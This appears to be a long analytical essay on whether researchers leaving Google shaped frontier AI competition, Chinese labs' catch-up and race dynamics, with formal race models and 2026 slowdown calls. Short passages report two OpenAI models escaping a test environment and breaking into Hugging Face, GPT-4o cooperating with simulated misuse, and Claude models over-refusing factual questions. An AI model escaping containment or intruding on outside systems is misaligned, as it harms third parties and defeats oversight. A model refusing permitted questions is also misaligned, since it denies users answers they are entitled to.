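Inflection came closest to the frontier. Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind, started it in 2022 with Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. The company planned to build a cluster of 22,000 H100 chips, which would have been among the largest in the world. On March 7, 2024, it released Inflection-2.5 and reported that the model achieved 94% of GPT-4's average score on a set of tests, using 40% as much training compute. The result was impressive for a company with about 70 employees, but GPT-4 was almost a year old. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft announced it had hired Suleyman and Simonyan. Most of Inflection's staff went with them, and Microsoft reportedly paid the company about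 $650 million, mainly to license its models.

That June, Luan, Adept's chief executive, and much of its remaining team went to Amazon. Vaswani and Parmar had already left to start another company. Adept said that continuing with its plan to train its own general models would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money. Google's deal for Character.AI's founders followed in August, and Character.AI then relied more on other developers' models.

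Training costs had risen very fast. Stanford's AI Index estimated that the compute to train GPT-4 cost $78 million and that the compute for Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, cost $191 million. Amodei said in the summer of 2024 that some models then in training cost closer to $1 billion. Character.AI's entire 2023 funding round would not have covered the compute for Gemini Ultra, and Adept's would have covered about a third of the cost of a $1 billion model. Both companies also had to pay their staff and run their products for customers.

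These startups moved talent from Google to other large companies but didn't add lasting contenders. Microsoft put Suleyman in charge of its consumer AI business. Two years later, Tom Hurd of Zeki Data told Nolan that Microsoft's superintelligence team was one of the rivals "eating into" DeepMind's share of European hires. A failed startup can therefore hurt Google's recruitment more than a surviving one.

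Well-funded startups still find it hard to keep their leaders. Safe Superintelligence lost its chief executive, Daniel Gross, to Meta in 2025. Axios reports that researchers choosing an employer care about access to computing power as well as pay, so a startup that can't afford enough chips may lose the people who could have helped it raise the money to buy them.

### Whether compute decided who stayed

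The three alumni laboratories at or near the frontier are also the three with by far the most compute. That fits the view that compute determined which laboratories succeeded, but success also makes it easier to get compute. For example, investors gave OpenAI far more money after ChatGPT's release than before it.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) considers whether a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute could keep up by inventing better methods, copying other people's, or training on the outputs of stronger models. It doubts that laboratories with less compute can invent methods faster, because testing them takes a lot of compute and richer laboratories can pay researchers more. Copying helps, but the leader can copy too, and it moves on during the months the copier spends on a training run. Training on a stronger model's outputs looks most promising and might make a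 laboratory's compute several times more effective. The paper tentatively concludes, from limited evidence, that the three together would not close a tenfold gap.

If that is right, Mistral, Cohere and Reflection could hire excellent people from Google and still not reach the frontier. Mistral's history fits that explanation. In February 2024 it launched a model that it ranked second to GPT-4 among those available to developers, but GPT-4 had already been out for eleven months. Laboratories with far more compute have since extended their lead over Mistral.

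Inflection's case suggests that compute alone does not explain which laboratories stayed competitive. The company had raised more than enough money to train another model, but its chatbot, Pi, had only about a million daily users, and its founders had no obvious way to pay for the model after that. Meta had more compute than SpaceXAI at the end of 2025 and is no more clearly a contender. A laboratory apparently needs a great deal of compute to keep competing, along with good methods and either customers or a very patient backer.

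Know-how and compute are also hard to separate because a researcher's reputation can help raise the money for chips. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) announced on December 2 that Discovery Loop had raised $1.2 billion from investors including Alphabet, or about $28 million for each of its 43 people. Few founders without a career like his could have raised that sum before selling anything. He wrote that the company was already running experiments "at a scale on par with much larger organizations".

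The same $1.2 billion would cover about nine days of OpenAI's planned $50 billion in compute spending for 2026. A founder's fame can get a company started, but it won't fund several generations of frontier models. Discovery Loop may not need to build them, because its stated aim is to solve problems in machine learning, science and engineering rather than to sell a general chatbot. It could succeed at this without becoming a contender in the sense used here.

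### Chinese laboratories without Google founders

China is the best test of whether former Google staff were essential to building a frontier laboratory. If they were, countries with few of them should have fallen far behind. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) argues that the American frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies can build competitive models. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, came out of Tsinghua University. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 trained entirely on Chinese chips.

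Some of Gul's evidence measures popularity rather than capability. Meituan's model reached the top three on OpenRouter within weeks, but developers there often choose a model because it is cheap. "Dozens" is much too high a count by the four-month standard. Moonshot clearly meets that standard on one broad index, but most of the other laboratories probably don't.

The best data on where such a laboratory's staff came from concern DeepSeek. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of the 356 people who wrote its seven main papers. They found career records for 271, of whom 145, or 53.5%, had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point. Only some of those 80 can have worked at Google, so former Google employees were at most a small minority.

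However, the 80 were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had spent their whole recorded careers in China. DeepSeek's core team was therefore more international than its staff as a whole, so the overall percentage may understate how much the company learned abroad.

DeepSeek then made it easier for others to follow. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that some Chinese laboratories began building large models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many companies took just six months to roughly match the best open models. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, from the newsletter aiproem, reports one explanation from people in the industry. They said that DeepSeek supplies a strong base model for free, and other laboratories close much of the remaining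 gap with further training. These companies could start from a working model without hiring anyone from Google.

American ideas have spread in similar ways. As Epoch AI recounts, a small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first such model, even though OpenAI had published little about how o1 worked.

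### How far behind the best open models are

The size of the remaining gap depends heavily on the test. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones on the Capabilities Index by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were about four months behind on average in the first months of 2026. Raschka found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in the summer and that K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. Moonshot, at least, seems to be catching up.

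Open models lag further on more specialised tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the best open model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, and a September finding that it was about seven months behind on a test of following furniture-assembly instructions from photographs. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Followers appear to gain more than leaders from tuning their models to public questions. If so, broad indexes that include such questions understate the gap.

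How much the gap matters also depends on the customer's needs. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and mainly wants fewer mistakes, while the other wants to hand over the longest task possible. Accuracy has an upper limit but task length doesn't, so Moonshot could soon be good enough for the first engineer and still fall well short of what the second wants.

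Even the longer estimates put the best Chinese laboratories less than a year behind the frontier. Papers, open models and capital would therefore probably have spread much of Google's know-how even if far fewer of its researchers had left. The spread might have been slower, and it would not necessarily have produced a laboratory that could take first place.

### Chinese researchers who learned at Google

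A list of former employees understates Google's influence in China. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, interned at Google and Meta before finishing his doctorate in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). As a student, he wrote with Google researchers two influential papers on improving the Transformer. His co-authors included Zihang Dai, who later helped found xAI, and Quoc Le, who helped found Discovery Loop. Yang's ties to Google are an important qualification to the comparison because Moonshot is the strongest Chinese contender.

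Yang's case doesn't support the claim about departures, though, because he was never a senior researcher whom Google failed to keep. He also published what he had worked on there. To prevent students from learning this way, Google would have had to stop working with them, and it would have lost many future employees.

Chinese companies have also hired experienced people from Google. Wu Yonghui, a DeepMind vice president, took charge of basic model research at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, according to TechNode's *Former Google DeepMind VP joins ByteDance as Seed team research lead* (2025). Yicai Global's *Qwen AI Head Quits* reports that Zhou Hao, formerly a senior researcher at DeepMind, took over the later stages of training for Alibaba's Qwen models in March 2026. But China's AI industry was already close behind when the two men joined it. Alibaba had launched Qwen in August 2023, and Wu's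 appointment came a month after DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed American investors.

A Google background has not guaranteed success in China either. Lee Kai-fu, who once ran Google's Chinese business, founded 01.ai in 2023 but said in early 2025 that it would stop training the very largest models. 01.ai co-founder Huang Wenhao had by then moved to ByteDance, where he came to report to Wu, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure*.

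A more serious objection is that Chinese laboratories have mostly followed advances made by others. Every model that has led the Capabilities Index since 2023 was American. DeepSeek's R1, an answer to OpenAI's o1, was 130 days behind when it appeared, by Raschka's count. In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens that way, when about 4 billion were enough to transfer many of R1's abilities to smaller models. If Sutskever and Amodei had stayed at Google, the Chinese companies might not have had o1 to imitate or Claude's outputs to train on.

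China is therefore good evidence that a laboratory can get close to the frontier without Google's alumni, but weaker evidence that one would have overtaken Google without them. Restrictions on Chinese laboratories may soon show how much of their progress depended on chips and on other companies' models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models could leave them as much as nine months behind. They would still have the same researchers, so a shortage of people from Google would probably not explain a gap that wide.

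## Whether the spread of know-how intensified the AI race

Google's former researchers helped turn a field that Google might have dominated into a contest between several companies. Competition usually gives customers better products for less money, but many people in AI fear that it also pushes laboratories to build dangerous systems before they know how to control them. The departures could have added to this pressure even if they did Google little lasting harm, because a rival can make Google hurry without overtaking it.

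### Race dynamics and ordinary competition

Race dynamics are pressure on developers to move faster or take less care because rivals might get ahead. They differ from ordinary competition mainly in who suffers the consequences. Google's shareholders will lose money if it has priced Gemini 4 Neon too low, but if it had skipped a month of safety tests to release the model sooner, it could have harmed people who had never used it.

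Speed alone is weak evidence of racing. Even without a rival, a laboratory might hurry because it is running out of money or because its researchers want to cure diseases. Better evidence is a company that, soon after a competitor succeeds, accepts a risk it had previously refused.

### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

The best-known model of an AI race comes from three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

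c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds someone else winning. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

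Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which gives it roughly an s − Δ chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Cutting its own precautions to win is therefore not worth it as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ / e

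The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of s = Δ / e, or total safety if the gap Δ is at least as large as e.

If enmity is 0.8 and the gap is a wide 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%. If the gap narrows to 0.2, the leader's safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75%. If the leader tried to keep its safety at 0.75 with the narrow gap, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.55. Its expected payoff would also be just under 0.55, much better than the 0.15 it could expect from letting the leader win. The leader therefore has to give up most of its precautions to stay in front when the gap is narrow.

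Adding teams makes a narrow gap more likely, because the average distance between the top two is µ / (n + 1). The outcome also depends on what the teams know. With µ = 1 and e = 0.8, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
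| 3 | 58% | 71% | 69% |
| 5 | 75% | 80% | 79% |

Nobody can measure µ or e for real companies, so the percentages are useful only for comparing one situation with another.

### How departures could affect the race

A researcher who leaves Google can change all four factors that matter in this model: the number of teams, the gap between them, their enmity and their information.

When capabilities are known, a new laboratory affects the leader's safety only if it ranks first or second, because the formula includes only the top two teams. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore have a large effect, while Mistral and Cohere would have none. Since most of the startups that Google's alumni founded don't affect the leader's safety in this case, it would be a mistake to add up the effects of "more teams" and "narrower gaps" as if they were separate.

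Researchers can also change the gap by joining an existing laboratory. *Racing to the Precipice* treats capability as a single number. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, describes capability as how quickly a firm can develop AI given its talent, money and other resources. A star researcher narrows the gap by moving from the leader to the second team and widens it by moving the other way. Ilya Sutskever narrowed the gap when he left Google in 2015 for a laboratory that didn't yet exist. The effect of the June 2026 moves is less clear. Anthropic then had the top model on the Intelligence Index, with OpenAI second and Google further back, so Noam Shazeer's move to OpenAI would have narrowed the gap at the top and John Jumper's move to Anthropic would have widened it.

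Personal ties might reduce enmity (e). If the gap is 0.2, halving e from 0.8 to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety, from 0.25 to 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, and people who used to work together should find it easier to build trust. Axios describes frontier AI as "a single, tightly connected ecosystem" in which companies invest in one another, use the same cloud providers and hire from the same small group. Google's stake in Anthropic reduces enmity in the model's sense, whether or not the two companies' staff like each other, because Google makes money if Anthropic wins.

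But people who leave to found a rival are often those who most distrust their old employer, so they add a team with high enmity to the race. Recruiting can also cause quarrels. Musk has said that hiring Sutskever for OpenAI ended his friendship with Google's co-founder Larry Page. In 2025 Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had used recruits to get xAI's secrets, which OpenAI denied. I would not count on friendship to offset the other effects of departures, and the record of lawsuits suggests that enmity has often risen.

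The effect of information is the hardest to predict. Armstrong and colleagues warned that the teams are safest when none of them knows anything about any team's capability, including its own. But laboratories constantly test their own models, so that situation no longer exists. A well-informed recruit moves them from knowing only their own capabilities toward knowing each other's. In the table, this slightly lowers the risk, but if capability matters twice as much (µ = 2), it raises the risk for two teams from 27% to 35%. The popular idea that staff who change laboratories make the race more dangerous by carrying information therefore does not always hold, even in the model that inspired it.

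### Where real companies differ from the model

In the model, whoever crosses a single finish line first takes everything. So far, though, leads in AI have lasted weeks and the company in third place has still earned billions, which could make racing less attractive. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) applies this argument to countries. It argues that because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, it makes little sense to give up lasting safety for such a brief lead. By this reasoning, the faster know-how spreads, the less a laboratory gains from rushing. The argument would fail if AI became so good at AI research that a lead of a few months kept growing.

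In the model, precautions only slow a team down. Readers on the forum LessWrong, in *AI arms race*, pointed out that developers may need some kinds of safety to make a system work in the real world. One of them also wanted to add a government regulator to the model. Both objections are good, because a coding agent that ignores its instructions is a bad product as well as a safety problem, and a company that causes an accident may have to stop work. OpenAI paused its model training in July 2026 after two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

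That accident also conflicts with the model's assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that one of the two AI models was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. If a laboratory can do harm without winning, then the departures that created laboratories in third or fifth place added some risk.

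Newer models drop some of the old assumptions, and their results suggest less harm from the spread of know-how. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that choose how much of their compute to devote to making AI more capable. A laboratory that speeds up improves its odds of winning a commercial prize but bears only part of the extra danger, because a catastrophe would ruin its rivals too. In the main example, the laboratories race through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that binds all three stretches the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4%.

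These numbers are mostly assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories in the model would choose to race at that speed. The model therefore can't show that real laboratories are racing, and is more useful for working out what would happen if they were.

Gan finds that adding laboratories makes each one race harder if the total danger stays the same. If every laboratory brings its own danger, each may slow down a little, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. Both results fit the view that dispersal made things worse. However, if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead by racing.

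Hiring spreads knowledge less widely than publishing does. A researcher who moves from Google to OpenAI brings knowledge, some of it months old, to one company, which keeps it secret. The two companies end up closer in capability, but each can still hope to win, which is roughly the situation that Armstrong and colleagues found most dangerous. By Gan's reasoning, DeepMind's stricter publication rules may have encouraged racing more than the departures did, though Google adopted them partly because rivals were using its ideas.

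*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can watch each other and change their pace of AI development at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and the danger grows as AI gets further ahead of it. A disaster would end both companies' profits. Both companies race when the danger is low. When it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and both can hold back out of self-interest, without a treaty or a law. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

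In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. In *Racing to the Precipice*, information was harmful partly because teams chose their level of safety once and could not respond to each other afterwards. Real laboratories can respond, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, so their model is more realistic on this point. If they are right, an employee who knows what a rival is building could make restraint easier for both companies, provided the rival is holding back.

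Which company is behind may matter as much as the size of the gap. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led players in a simplified race to choose unsafe development. Its calculations also resemble Fudenberg and Koh's. If players must commit to being always safe or always unsafe, only the unsafe choice is stable when the maximum risk of disaster is below about 52%, only the safe choice is stable above about 92%, and both are stable in between. Google was behind in December 2022 and for much of 2026.

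### OpenAI's founders and Google

In May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought nobody could stop people from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a project whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

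Google had bought DeepMind the year before, and OpenAI's founders feared what one company might do with a very powerful technology. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk that OpenAI existed partly to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.

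In the Oxford model's terms, OpenAI's founders had high enmity toward Google, which requires only a belief that the world would be worse off if Google won, not dislike of anyone there. OpenAI also warned in its 2018 charter of a race without time for adequate safety precautions, and promised to stop competing with a careful project and start helping it if that project got close to AGI first.

Altman, who had never worked at Google's laboratories, wrote his email about seven months before OpenAI announced that Sutskever was joining. The wish to compete with Google therefore came before Sutskever's departure and helped cause it. Sutskever then made OpenAI a much more serious competitor, but Altman and Musk would have looked for someone else if he had refused.

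Google's own success also gave Microsoft a reason to compete. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, warned his bosses in an email that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of machine learning scale". He was worried by Google's progress with language models, including BERT, which Google had published. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the following month. The email became public in 2024 through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google. Scott was reacting to Google's success rather than to researchers leaving it, and he would have had more to worry about if Google had kept them all.

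### Two "code reds"

Google's response to ChatGPT is the clearest case of racing in this history. Before ChatGPT, Google had kept LaMDA from the public because it might give wrong answers. In January 2023, a few weeks after the company's managers declared their "code red", The New York Times reported on a presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI. The presentation also described a "green lane" to speed up reviews of whether products were fair and ethical.

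That April, Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible-innovation team, had overruled colleagues who thought Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. Gennai said a group of senior leaders had made the final decision and approved only a limited, experimental launch. Google said responsible AI remained a priority. Even by Google's account, within months it had released the kind of product it had been holding back.

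That February, after Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge, "I want people to know that we made them dance," referring to Google.

The departures contributed to this indirectly. If OpenAI would have been slower without Sutskever, Google's code red would have come later too. None of the other departures contributed nearly as much. Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas released Character.ai's chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, but Google did not declare an emergency then.

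Three years later, OpenAI declared its own code red. Altman announced it in a memo to employees on December 1, 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. OpenAI would postpone its work on advertising and on agents for shopping and health, and concentrate on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. It released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo.

Much of this looks like ordinary competition. Customers would want a company to drop advertising to improve its main product, and the memo, as newspapers reported it, did not call for less safety testing. OpenAI must have done most of the work on GPT-5.2 before Gemini 3 appeared. The episode is decent evidence that rivals affect OpenAI's priorities, but much weaker evidence that they make it careless.

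Departures from Google may not be what drives the race. The threat to OpenAI came from a revived Google with Shazeer back on its staff, so retaining or rehiring researchers can intensify a race as much as losing them. Altman said in December 2025 that OpenAI had declared an earlier code red that year when DeepSeek became popular. Former Google employees were at most a small minority of DeepSeek's staff.

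### Hassabis's slower path

Demis Hassabis has said repeatedly that he would have preferred AI to develop more slowly. He told The Guardian in August 2025 that, if he had had his way, "we would have left it in the lab for longer" and done more work like AlphaFold. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that a somewhat slower pace would help society get the technology right.

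These remarks and Google's behaviour before ChatGPT both support the idea that it would have moved more slowly without a strong rival. But the executives who kept LaMDA private talked mostly about Google's reputation, and a company protecting its reputation will not always make the same choices as one protecting the public. It might hold back a chatbot that makes embarrassing mistakes and still train a much more dangerous system for internal use.

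Hassabis also had a good reason to tell the story this way, because it makes Google's late start look responsible. His laboratory has since moved as quickly as any other, releasing four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks. He could still be sincere. Someone who wants everyone to slow down may think it pointless to slow down alone, which makes a race hard to stop.

### Several laboratories or one

The Oxford model supports the idea that the world would have been safer with Google far ahead only because it leaves out two risks. Its leader chooses total safety when the gap is wide because it understands the danger perfectly and loses everything in a disaster, but a real company with no close rival might be complacent or wrong about its own system. The model also omits the harm to the public if the AI works as intended and its owner abuses it. OpenAI's founders feared this outcome most, and preventing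 a race does not address it.

Several laboratories can check one another's claims. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated too readily with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. If only one company had such models, it could still have asked outsiders to test them, but it would have had less reason to publish embarrassing findings, and the outsiders would have had no comparable models of their own.

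Employees also benefit, because a researcher who thinks a laboratory is reckless can move to another without leaving the field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) describes using this mobility to influence other companies. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei writes that "almost without fail," those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have said so. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and argues that Anthropic can make the whole industry safer than it would have been without the company.

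Amodei is describing his own company's success, which is a reason to discount his account somewhat. But the mechanism is plausible, and models of racing leave out this benefit of staff mobility. It can work only if researchers are scarce, have several good employers to choose from and care about safety. Those conditions also make it hard for Google to keep its staff.

Amodei also concedes the main objection, writing that a leading company has more influence over its rivals, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic now makes the best public model, so the objection applies to it more than to most companies. Nobody can say whether its safety research and its example have outweighed the pressure it puts on Google and OpenAI. It seems clear that OpenAI's founders did not get what they wanted. They hoped to avoid a dangerous monopoly by building a careful alternative, but they ended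 up racing Google and then their own former colleagues.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself, according to the text reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

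The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause". The statement is better evidence that employees feel they are in a race than that they are leaving it.

Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone slowed down. If that is right, statements of goodwill are nearly worthless, because each company would break its promise. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the danger is serious enough, each company prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The main problem is then trust, which public statements could help to build.

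State politicians tried to encourage that trust. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted in early September, the legislators who led the drafting of what they called the country's three strongest state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to work together. They thought coordinated efforts to pace AI development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further than the July statement, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the Hugging Face break-in suggested that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on common limits,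 and that governments then seek a global agreement. Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all said the same day that they agreed on the need for a slower pace.

Some of the pressure on Amodei came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic. Coxon quit the industry a few days before the essay appeared, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. People who move between laboratories can tell the public what those laboratories have in common, as well as tell one laboratory what another is doing.

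Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is a recipe for terrible outcomes but notes that Anthropic, which proposed a slowdown, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. A limit on every company's speed could protect both the leader's position and the public, and outsiders can't easily separate the two effects. Support from Musk and Hassabis is a little more convincing because their companies were then behind, though a company that is behind may also welcome a chance to catch up.

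The first joint commitment was weak. On September 29, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation and notes that OpenAI launched a large set of new products the same day. The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan calculates that it would not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by going faster. Its audits could still make each step safer. They could also make later restraint easier if they reveal what companies are building in private, based on Fudenberg and Koh's model.

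Anthropic has also slowed its own work. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help to improve the next one, and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors apparently did not expect the delay to hurt it. Still, the six-week postponement is a real sacrifice in an industry where the median lead lasts about seven weeks. In Gan's model, when one laboratory holds back, its rivals slow down only partially, and the industry gains much less safety than it would from a rule that binds everyone.

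By early December, OpenAI and Google showed little sign of slowing down. Both had released stronger models since endorsing Amodei's call, but releases are an imperfect measure because work on those models had started long before September. The start dates of the companies' next big training runs will be more informative, though only outside evaluators may be able to confirm them.

Rivals outside the United States limit how much any of these companies will slow down. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI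 first.

The spread of know-how makes this disagreement more urgent. If the best Chinese laboratory were five years behind, American companies could agree among themselves to take an extra two years. With Moonshot only about three months behind by one measure, they have much less time to spare. But Chinese laboratories caught up mostly without Google's former staff, so the industry would have gained very little time even if Google had kept all its famous scientists.
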